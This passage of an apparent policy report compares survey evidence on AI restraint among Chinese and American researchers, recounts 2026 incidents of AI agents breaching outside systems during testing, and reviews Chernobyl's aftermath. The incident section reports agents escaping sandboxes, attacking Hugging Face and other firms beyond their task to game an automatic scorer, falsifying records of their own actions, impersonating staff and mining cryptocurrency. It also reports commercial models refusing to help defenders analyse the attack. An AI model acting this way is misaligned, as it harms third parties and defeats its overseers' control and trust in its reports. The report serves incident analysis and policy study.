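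A month later, Sandle (2026) wrote in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the Cybernews poll again, with those who want a complete stop added to those who want a slower pace, so it would be unwise to count the two headlines as separate findings.

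In a survey that Tech Brew (2025) covered, four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. Those who disagreed did not necessarily want development to slow down, since someone content with the current pace could also disagree.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* the team argues that such answers are valuable for what they reveal about researchers' perceptions, not as predictions. Only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, according to Portfolio. This is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud or surveillance. But public statements about extinction are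 a poor guide to most researchers' main worries.

Panels of AI risk specialists cannot replace any of these surveys, especially for China. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views. Nearly all of its 272 participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of the 211 who gave a region, only 17 were from Asia.

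### What surveys in China have asked

Zeng Yi's group has run two relevant surveys in China. The first, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), collected 1,032 valid answers between May and July 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. It used "strong AI" to mean both human-level AI and superintelligence. About 68% of respondents thought strong AI would pose an existential risk to humanity, and 77% thought people should develop it anyway.

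These views need not conflict, because the questions allowed only crude answers. Someone who sees a 5% risk of extinction can truthfully say that the risk exists, and someone who wants strong AI built in 2100 can truthfully say that it should be developed. Zeng and Sun did not ask how fast it should happen. Because the answers are so crude, comparing their 68% with the 51% from AI Impacts does not show that Chinese researchers are more frightened.

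The sample is also a problem, because Zeng and Sun published the questionnaire online and shared it on the messaging service WeChat, so nobody can calculate a response rate. Only 29% of the respondents were AI scholars or worked in AI research and development. The most interesting respondents are the 63 senior scientists who held honours from Chinese scientific societies or from BAAI. Their answers were close to everyone else's, with 72% seeing an existential risk and 79% favouring development, so at least half of them must have held both views.

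The second survey did ask about restraint. Within a week of the pause letter of March 2023, the group had 566 anonymous answers from people in China. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) gives the results:

| Answer to the proposed pause | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|
| Support a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.4% |
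| Support a six-month pause on all large models | 5.7% |
| Do not support a pause | 30.6% |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.5% |

Among people who worked on large models or elsewhere in AI, total support was a little lower, at just over 27%. Nearly 46% of those who worked on large models opposed the pause, but 81% of the same group wanted a compulsory framework for ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in public services. The percentages for that group are consistent with a sample of only 70 people, so they are rough estimates at best.

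The 30% who thought that a pause would not work may be the most important group for an international agreement. Some of them wrote that a true stop was impossible. They doubt that a pause could be enforced, and might change their minds if somebody showed them how to check that others had stopped. Chinese opinion is evenly divided without this 30%, but looks hostile to a pause by almost two to one if they are counted as opponents.

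The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, published a survey of students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, which train many of China's AI researchers. The students were broadly less concerned about AI risks than people in the United States and Europe. But the survey covered students of all kinds, not researchers, so the result is at most a hint about the next generation of researchers.

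No survey since the start of 2025 appears to have asked researchers in China, as a group, about restraint, although one published only in Chinese might have gone unnoticed abroad. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on what the risks are and which remedies look promising. The paper predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority, but says the survey could reveal unsuspected agreement across borders.

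### Who counts as a Chinese researcher

Anyone comparing the views of American and Chinese researchers would first have to decide whether to classify them by place of work, nationality or where they took their first degree. Yao Shunyu, for example, changed countries by the first measure when he left OpenAI for Tencent. The sample for AI Impacts' 2024 survey must include many people from China, but the published summaries do not break down the answers by country.

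The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that 850 researchers answer a survey, and that they fall into these groups:

- 200 Chinese citizens who took their first degree in China and work there, of whom 40 want a slower pace
- 100 Chinese citizens who took their first degree in China and work in the United States, of whom 50 do
- 100 American citizens who took their first degree in China and work in the United States, of whom 60 do
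- 50 Chinese citizens who took their first degree in the United States and work in China, of whom 20 do
- 400 American citizens who took their first degree in the United States and work there, of whom 160 do

| "Chinese" or "American" by | Chinese researchers who want a slower pace | American researchers who want a slower pace | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of work | 60 of 250 (24%) | 270 of 600 (45%) | 21 points |
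| Nationality | 110 of 350 (31%) | 220 of 500 (44%) | 13 points |
| Place of first degree | 150 of 400 (38%) | 180 of 450 (40%) | 2 to 3 points |

In the example, a wide gap between the two countries almost disappears even though nobody has changed their mind. The best definition depends on the purpose. Place of work is the natural choice for studying whether Chinese laboratories would accept a limit, because governments regulate the laboratories on their own territory. Place of first degree is better for studying whether a Chinese education changes how people see AI.

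### Non-response and translation

Nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited did not reply. If 34% of those who replied want a slower pace but only 20% of the others do, the share among everyone invited is about 21%. If half of the others do, it is about 48%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a check for this bias in the 2023 round, which found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but such checks only cover traits that the surveyors can look up. People who dismiss AI risk may ignore the invitation whatever group they belong to, and so may people too busy building models.

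Researchers in China also have a political reason to stay silent. Those who doubt that an online questionnaire is anonymous may skip it or choose answers close to the official line. This would tend to hide support for a pause more than worry about loss of control, because officials now express that worry too.

Small changes in wording can have large effects on survey answers, even within one language. In the 2024 survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the difference.

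Translation can also change what a survey question means. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese respondent who wants more research on AI *anquan* may be thinking of hackers, while an American who wants more "AI safety" research is thinking of loss of control. Logogram notes that Zhang Bo distinguishes *lanyong*, deliberate abuse, from *wuyong*, accidental misuse. English speakers can call both "misuse", so a translator who picked the wrong Chinese word would turn a question about deliberate abuse into one about accidents.

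### Public opinion is a separate matter

The best-known difference between the two countries comes from polls of the general public. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the consulting firm KPMG, in which 69% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35% of Americans. The newspaper suggests several reasons for the gap. Chinese companies have focused on useful applications, and most leading models are free. The government promotes AI heavily, and censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes. Many Chinese people also associate new technology with their country's rapid rise out of poverty.

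*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans hold this view, while 8% think development is too slow. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

The contrast needs some caution even as a comparison of publics. ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence* notes that people in some countries are more likely to answer "don't know" than people in others, which distorts international rankings. It also cites an earlier poll in which 77% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on life and work, and a study in which only 17% of Chinese respondents supported private companies' use of facial recognition, a smaller share than in the United States.

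Researchers' views can't be inferred from public opinion in their country. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. That 39-point gap is larger than the 34-point gap between the Chinese and American publics in the KPMG survey, though the questions were different.

People can view AI favourably and still support restraint. Of the people in China who answered the 2023 questionnaire on the pause, 86% thought large models would be good for society. Yet a third of the whole sample supported a pause, and 91% wanted compulsory safety rules.

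## Accidents and near misses with AI systems so far

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computer systems without being instructed to. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since admitted similar break-ins. Nobody has reported any injuries, but these incidents are the closest thing frontier AI has to an accident record.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that a swarm of autonomous AI agents had entered part of its production systems over a weekend. It did not know whose agents they were. They had taken credentials and reached some internal data, but the company found no sign that they had altered its public models. It reported the break-in to law enforcement.

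The agents belonged to OpenAI, which wrote in its technical report of 26 August that it had been measuring how well two models could attack software, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. One of the models, an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. On 8 July the agents escaped their sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected with cybersecurity tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, a figure from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks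 before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had exposed its data. Two days later an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and OpenAI disclosed their role publicly on 21 July. The public learned of the attack three days after it ended, and of OpenAI's role eight days after it ended. This was fast compared with the cases below, mainly thanks to Hugging Face.

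OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the problem reached an outsider, according to its own timeline. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using internal software in unintended ways, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity took that software out of service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the breakout. The company concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", a claim no court has tested.

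METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the best evidence on why the agents did it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Their written reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Some noted that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

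METR's investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices, with so much text to read that they left much of the analysis to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident. But METR could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face's investigators had to infer from traces on their own servers that the agents were looking for the test's solutions.

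Hugging Face's defenders first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. The providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The defenders then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. This supports LeCun's view that open models help defenders, though an attacker could have downloaded the same model.

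### Similar breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, a Claude model had broken into real systems, at three organisations in all. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluator, Irregular.

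At the first organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. At the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems. An internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and entered a third company's application.

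The earliest of these break-ins happened in April. Anthropic found all three on 24 July, told the evaluator and tried to reach the victims on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July, about three months after the earliest case. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins, and they might still not know about them if OpenAI had kept quiet.

Anthropic argues that the cause was closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. That is convincing for the internal test model, which stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real, but less so for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but says three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

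Meta's case is much harder to assess. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that the company admitted the breach on 5 August and attributes it to a configuration error, as at Anthropic. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites unnamed sources as saying that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the victim's internal systems. That would make the breach more intrusive than most of the other cases, in which the agents mainly read and copied data. Meta did not name the victim, and Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, describes its statement as very brief and vague, so outsiders can't judge the damage or the delay from it.

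Google took the longest to confirm its incident. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May during a test run by the contractor Irregular, but Google confirmed this only in September, according to a press report quoted by Willison (2026). The same report links Irregular to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The incidents at these four companies may therefore partly reflect problems with one contractor's test environments, so they shouldn't be counted as four fully separate warnings about AI.

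An experiment in October suggests that instructions also affect how agents behave. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian article that relays American reporting, describes about 40 agents that the research company Trajectory Labs ordered to find the answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. Trajectory repeatedly instructed them never to stop or give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and posed as members of its staff. Epoch noticed the activity, set up a channel for the agents to write to its employees, and received 487 messages through it in three hours. Epoch could not confirm Trajectory's statement that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it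 gave its agents in the Hugging Face case, so outsiders cannot tell how far the wording influenced them.

### Cases that came out late or remain unpublished

In late September it emerged that OpenAI agents had also breached an Australian government website, a portal of the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, lists this breach alongside attempts to hack US government sites and a leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that, according to the state's complaint, agents gained access to foreign government databases with sensitive health information. If those databases include the Australian one, ordinary people had most to lose in this case, because a medical history can't be changed like a password. The allegation is unproven, and nobody has shown that the agents passed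 on any patient's records.

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only once independent researchers had discovered them. According to IBTimes UK's summary of California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, but had made only 27 of these public. These were not necessarily successful attacks. OpenAI replied, in a statement quoted by The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem.

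Other counts are far higher or lower because they measure different things. METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Mills's unnamed sources say OpenAI and Anthropic are reviewing tens of thousands of incidents, but these include failed attempts and tests meant to provoke bad behaviour. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the laboratory.

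The rate also depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 were about one in 23,500. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents in a UK AI Security Institute study took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Neither rate measures how often a product in ordinary use would do the same.

### Misuse: espionage, a simulated worm and a biology trial

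In the cases described above, the agents did things their operators didn't want. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an attack in which AI did roughly what its users asked. The company said a group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. It had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, though the credentials Claude reported obtaining sometimes didn't work. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September.

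The evidence for all this comes from Anthropic, which published little that outsiders could use to check who was responsible. The case does show one advantage of closed models, since Anthropic could watch the activity and ban the accounts, while the developer of an open-weight model could have done neither.

The simulated worm of September 2026 targeted a Chinese app, Tencent's WeChat, which more than a billion people in China use to talk, pay and do business. Calif, a small security company in California, built the attack with AI tools. Thorbecke writes that the attack could take full control of an account within seconds, while the user saw only an incoming call from a contact. Calif reported the flaw to Tencent, which fixed it quickly, and no real user lost anything.

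The demonstration came close to what Chinese officials say they fear. In an essay published that month, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed deepfakes and influence operations first among AI's dangers, followed by cyberattacks that harvest personal data. A WeChat worm could be used for both. But Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, thinks it would be wrong to conclude that AI development should slow down, because the flaws already exist and AI can help find and fix them. The case therefore supports prompt notification across borders, which is the mildest degree of restraint, but gives no particular support to slowing down.

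The gravest harm blamed on AI products is violence and self-harm to which chatbots allegedly contributed. Reuters mentions more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, and suits by eight American states alleging that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened its safeguards. The courts will have to decide how much the chatbot contributed. Even if the plaintiffs are right, deaths linked to a chatbot case by case may never affect the public as much as a single visible disaster would.

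The best experimental evidence on biological weapons is more reassuring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet while working in a real laboratory. Their tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

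The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Pooling the separate tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI was a hindrance) to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices a virologist's skills, but weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which nobody appears to have tested in the same way.

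### Why the Chinese record is thinner

Almost every case above involves an American developer. One of the few about a Chinese system comes from a competitor, the Canadian company Cohere. According to The Vanguard USA, Cohere said in October 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. The account is second-hand, and there is no known victim.

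Alibaba researchers described a more serious case in a few paragraphs of a long technical paper about an agent called ROME. During training, the agent began using the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. A firewall at Alibaba's cloud business flagged the activity, which the team first took for an ordinary security problem. The only reported harm was to Alibaba itself. The researchers deserve credit for publishing the case, but a technical paper reaches far fewer people than a public announcement.

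Since November 2025, China's cyberspace regulator has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, in most cases within four hours, and within one hour if critical infrastructure is involved. The rules cover network security in general, so they would probably apply to an AI agent that broke into a hospital's systems but not to one that cheated on a test. There is no general duty to publish the reports, and the censored press cannot be relied on to cover the incidents. The Chinese state may therefore learn of an accident sooner than the American public would, while researchers abroad never hear of it.

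International records of AI incidents also have gaps. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor that relies on news coverage, so it misses whatever the news doesn't report. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is one such entry, and the site labels its summary as AI-generated. European law may not help much either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach.

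There is clearly less disclosure in China, but it is unknown whether there are also fewer accidents, and the thin record is poor evidence that there are. In early July 2026, the public did not know about the break-ins by Claude and Gemini, which had begun in April and May. They became public only after a victim published an account, OpenAI admitted responsibility and Anthropic searched its files. Without those events, the American record would look much emptier.

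China may still have had fewer incidents. Chinese engineers say their country's best models trail the American ones, and a weaker model is less likely to get out of a sandbox. Chinese laboratories may also run fewer tests in which a model with its safeguards turned off attacks software. But a laboratory that tests less will have fewer accidents during tests and will also know less about what its models can do, so a short list of incidents could be a bad sign.

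### How close these cases came to a Chernobyl moment

None of these cases meets the definition of a Chernobyl moment, because none caused mass harm or has been shown to have caused a lasting loss of trust. They happened in different ways, and different things would have had to change for each to become a disaster.

| Case | Route | What would have had to differ for mass harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Loss of control, in the everyday sense | A target such as a hospital or power company, and agents that disabled systems instead of copying from them |
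| Anthropic's three breaches | Mostly an unreliable system: wrong settings and a model misled about them | A destructive package on thousands of machines that run essential services, instead of on 15 |
| Meta and Google | Apparently an unreliable system, though little is public | The same changes of target and purpose |
| Australian website | Loss of control, in the everyday sense | Large-scale exposure or alteration of medical records |
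| Espionage campaign | Misuse | Sabotage instead of spying, and success against many more targets |
| WeChat worm | Misuse, simulated | Criminals or a hostile state finding the flaw before Calif did |

The Hugging Face case fits the everyday definition of loss of control because OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing and so could not stop them. It falls far short of the 2026 Safety Report's definition because the company began shutting the tests down within a day or so of the alert. Like the Chernobyl accident as CNAS described it, the case involved a design flaw and a series of human errors. The flaw was in the training, which sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's report on OpenAI's findings.

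The economist Kenneth Rogoff concedes in *The AI arms race is putting safety last* (Pearls and Irritations) that the test was not representative, because OpenAI had weakened the safeguards, and that the agents did no serious harm, such as breaking into a central bank. OpenAI and Anthropic both say the safeguards on their released products would have caught or blocked behaviour like the agents'. But companies run their most capable models without those safeguards whenever they measure what a new model can do.

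The choice of target is less reassuring. The agents went to Hugging Face because they expected to find material there about their test, and the published accounts give no reason to think they would have avoided a hospital that held the same material. Chance played an even larger part in the Anthropic cases, where one victim shared its name with a fictional company and another installed the wrong package. The damage stayed small in most of these cases because the agents only needed to copy data or capture credentials to complete their tasks. An agent that had to switch something off to complete its task might have done so.

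Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison quotes, describes how a similar failure could spread outside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents passed messages to each other through shared software. Green argues that personal assistants that can read email and WhatsApp would have the ingredients of a worm if they did the same.

How quickly a company can stop its agents matters as much as what they attack, and the record on this has improved somewhat. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent allegedly escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the California complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, compared with more than a week in July, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. That delay is harmless when an agent is talking to a chatbot, but it could allow serious damage if the agent has reached a power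 grid.

Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off. One of the outside investigators disagrees in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The agents tried to falsify their own records, which lends that worry some support, because more capable agents might do so without anyone noticing. However, the attempts METR found were small, and Hugging Face caught the intruders without seeing the agents' records.

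California has sued, other states are investigating, and legislators are debating mandatory security audits. But lawsuits and bills are weak evidence of public opinion, and it will take years to find out whether any loss of trust lasts.

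## What the Chernobyl accident changed and what it did not

The incidents of 2026 are too recent and too mild to show how people would respond to an AI disaster, so those trying to predict the response usually turn to Chernobyl. That accident quickly led to treaties on sharing information. People disagree about how much it slowed reactor construction, and it probably did less for arms control than is often assumed.

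### How the reactor exploded

In 1986 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), part of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), relied on what Soviet scientists said and put most of the blame for the accident on the reactor's operators. INSAG revised that judgement in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, after two Soviet committees had revealed much more about the reactor's design.

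In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release heat and more neutrons. Water carries the heat away, and control rods absorb neutrons to slow the reaction. In the Chernobyl type, the RBMK, the water also absorbed neutrons, so when it boiled into steam the reaction could speed up, producing more heat and more steam. Calculations made after the accident suggest that, with the fuel in its usual state, losing all the water would have added four to five times the reactivity needed for a runaway surge. The design documents had said that steam would slow the reaction.

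The control rods could make matters worse by briefly raising the power during an emergency shutdown. Each rod had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, and graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. When a fully withdrawn rod started to descend, its graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there sped up before the absorber arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

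Soviet engineers had seen signs of both problems. In 1975 an accident at a reactor in Leningrad indicated that local surges could damage the core, and in 1983 staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered what the rods did. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised to correct the fault, but never did. The staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident.

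The test that destroyed the reactor had a sensible purpose. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* explains that the crew wanted to learn how long a turbine could power the cooling pumps after the main electricity supply failed. In a test the year before, the turbine's power had run down too quickly, so engineers had a new voltage regulator to try.

On 25 April 1986 the operators disconnected the emergency cooling system, with the chief engineer's permission, and ran the reactor at half power for about 11 hours longer than the test required. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. Shortly after midnight the power fell to 30 megawatts, and the operators could only raise it back to 200, although the test called for 700. By then they had withdrawn nearly all the control rods too far for the rods to stop the reaction quickly. The computer that calculated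 how much control they had left was about 50 metres from their console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The operators did not know that a low figure meant the reactor was unstable.

The operators changed the procedure on the spot instead of stopping the test. At 01:23 on 26 April they shut off the turbine. The four pumps it powered slowed down, so less water flowed through the core and more of it turned to steam. The emergency shutdown then inserted the control rods, graphite first. The power surged and fuel channels burst. The enclosure around the core could withstand the steam from only two burst channels, so the pressure lifted its 2,000-tonne cover and tore the other channels apart.

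INSAG was not certain what began the surge, but thought the rods were probably decisive. A contributor to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International disputed part of the revised account, arguing that the water entering the core was not as close to boiling as most experts assumed. INSAG still criticised the operators, above all for improvising, though it found that some of the rules they had supposedly broken did not exist. It also blamed the whole Soviet nuclear industry, whose regulator was too weak to resist the pressure for production.

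### The delay and the treaties

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports that the Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents about the accident. The government acknowledged it publicly on 28 April, after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. According to The Cipher Brief, the state news agency followed its short statement with a list of American nuclear mishaps. The Politburo records in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) document the cover-up and the leadership's shock.

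Diplomacy then moved fast. On 9 May the Soviet government told the IAEA it was willing to share information, and in late August its scientists explained the accident to foreign experts in Vienna. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, states adopted two treaties.

The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires governments to report the time, place and nature of an accident that may send a significant amount of radiation into another country. Reporting other nuclear accidents, such as those with weapons, is voluntary. The treaty came into force in October 1986, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency now counts 136 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lets each government decide whether it can help and on what terms. In 1989 the companies that run reactors founded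 the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which sends experts from one plant to inspect another and shares lessons from mishaps. Members of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety submit reports on their civilian power plants for the others to criticise, but face no penalty for a bad report.

These changes were all milder forms of restraint, namely notification and shared standards. No government had to build fewer reactors or weapons. The notification treaty would not have prevented Chernobyl, because it covers releases of radiation and not the discovery of a dangerous design. If the Soviet Union had been a party in 1983, it could have kept quiet about the dangerous design discovered at Ignalina without breaking the treaty. The operators' association comes closer to filling that gap. An AI agreement that covered only actual disasters would leave the same gap.

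### Did the accident stop the building of reactors?

Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* reports that about 20 new reactors came into service each year in the 15 years before Chernobyl, and that five years after the accident the average was four. This fall is weak evidence of the accident's effect, because reactors take years to build and the number that opened around 1990 depended largely on decisions made before 1986.

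Companies had been losing interest in building reactors for some time before Chernobyl. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) dates the drop in construction starts to 1977, when high interest rates and weak demand for electricity were already hurting the industry. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody has traced a death or illness to that accident, but American companies later canceled nearly 100 reactor orders.

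Csereklyei tried to separate these causes using data from 31 countries between 1965 and 2009, and found that Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide while Three Mile Island did not. In some regions, Chernobyl's effect wore off after ten to thirty years. A 2012 study by Fuhrmann, which Csereklyei cites, found that both accidents mattered. The evidence that Chernobyl had some effect is therefore fairly good, but the result for Three Mile Island depends on the statistical model.

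Makarin and colleagues attribute a much larger effect to Chernobyl, and to the people who exploited it. In their preliminary study of 34 countries, the yearly growth in working reactors fell by 0.7 to 1.2 per country in democracies and by at most 0.3 elsewhere. American politicians who took money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, a link that did not exist before the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions spoke against nuclear power more often than they had before.

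The number of working reactors is a poor measure of an immediate reaction. The American total kept rising after 1979, when new construction had largely stopped, because companies were finishing plants they had already begun. Part of the sudden break in 1986 may likewise be a delayed result of choices made in the 1970s.

Government responses also varied with politics. Italy closed all four of its plants after a referendum in 1987, but Sweden's ruling coalition resisted heavy public pressure to speed up its planned exit from nuclear power. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* describes how the Ukrainian parliament imposed a five-year halt on new construction only in 1990, once Ukrainians could elect opponents of nuclear power. Public anger seems to matter most where people can express it by voting or a rival industry can use it.

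Secrecy probably added to the anger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that people came to associate Chernobyl, and later the Fukushima accident in Japan, with corruption, a lack of transparency and decisions made by too few people. A company that hides an AI accident to protect the technology's reputation therefore risks losing more trust if the truth comes out.

### The accident and arms control

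Mikhail Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000 in a letter of 14 January 1986, three months before the accident. This timing weakens Soviet–American arms control as a precedent for a disaster bringing rivals together, though it is still the most hopeful one. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that many American officials treated the letter as propaganda, while President Ronald Reagan welcomed it. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, traces Gorbachev's attitude partly to moral revulsion at nuclear weapons. Some of his reformist colleagues were shocked after they first had to sign documents about these weapons.

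Chernobyl may still have made the danger of nuclear war more vivid. In a television address in May 1986, Gorbachev presented the accident as a warning about nuclear war and extended his halt to Soviet nuclear tests, which the United States did not join. That October he and Reagan met in Reykjavik and nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons. The deal would have needed "an exceptional level of trust" (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), which the two governments lacked. In December 1987 they signed a treaty to eliminate one class of missiles. The accident probably strengthened a conviction that Gorbachev already held, but it did not create one in Washington, so it is weak support for the hope that an AI disaster would persuade two reluctant governments to slow down.

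### Is China the likelier site of an AI disaster?

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the research institute CNAS argue that the danger of AI accidents is greatest in China. They reason that a country trying to catch up will take more risks than the leader, and that censorship produces "disaster amnesia", because people who never hear about past accidents can't demand better safety. They also argue that officials who fear for their careers hide bad news until a small problem has become a large one. Chinese authorities covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. Seven million people had left Wuhan before the government acknowledged, on 20 January 2020, that the Covid-19 virus could spread between humans.

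In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley calls China a "hotbed" for AI catastrophe, as the Soviet Union was for nuclear catastrophe. Drexel recommends watching Chinese laboratories and limiting their access to advanced chips. He doubts China would follow international norms without solid verification.

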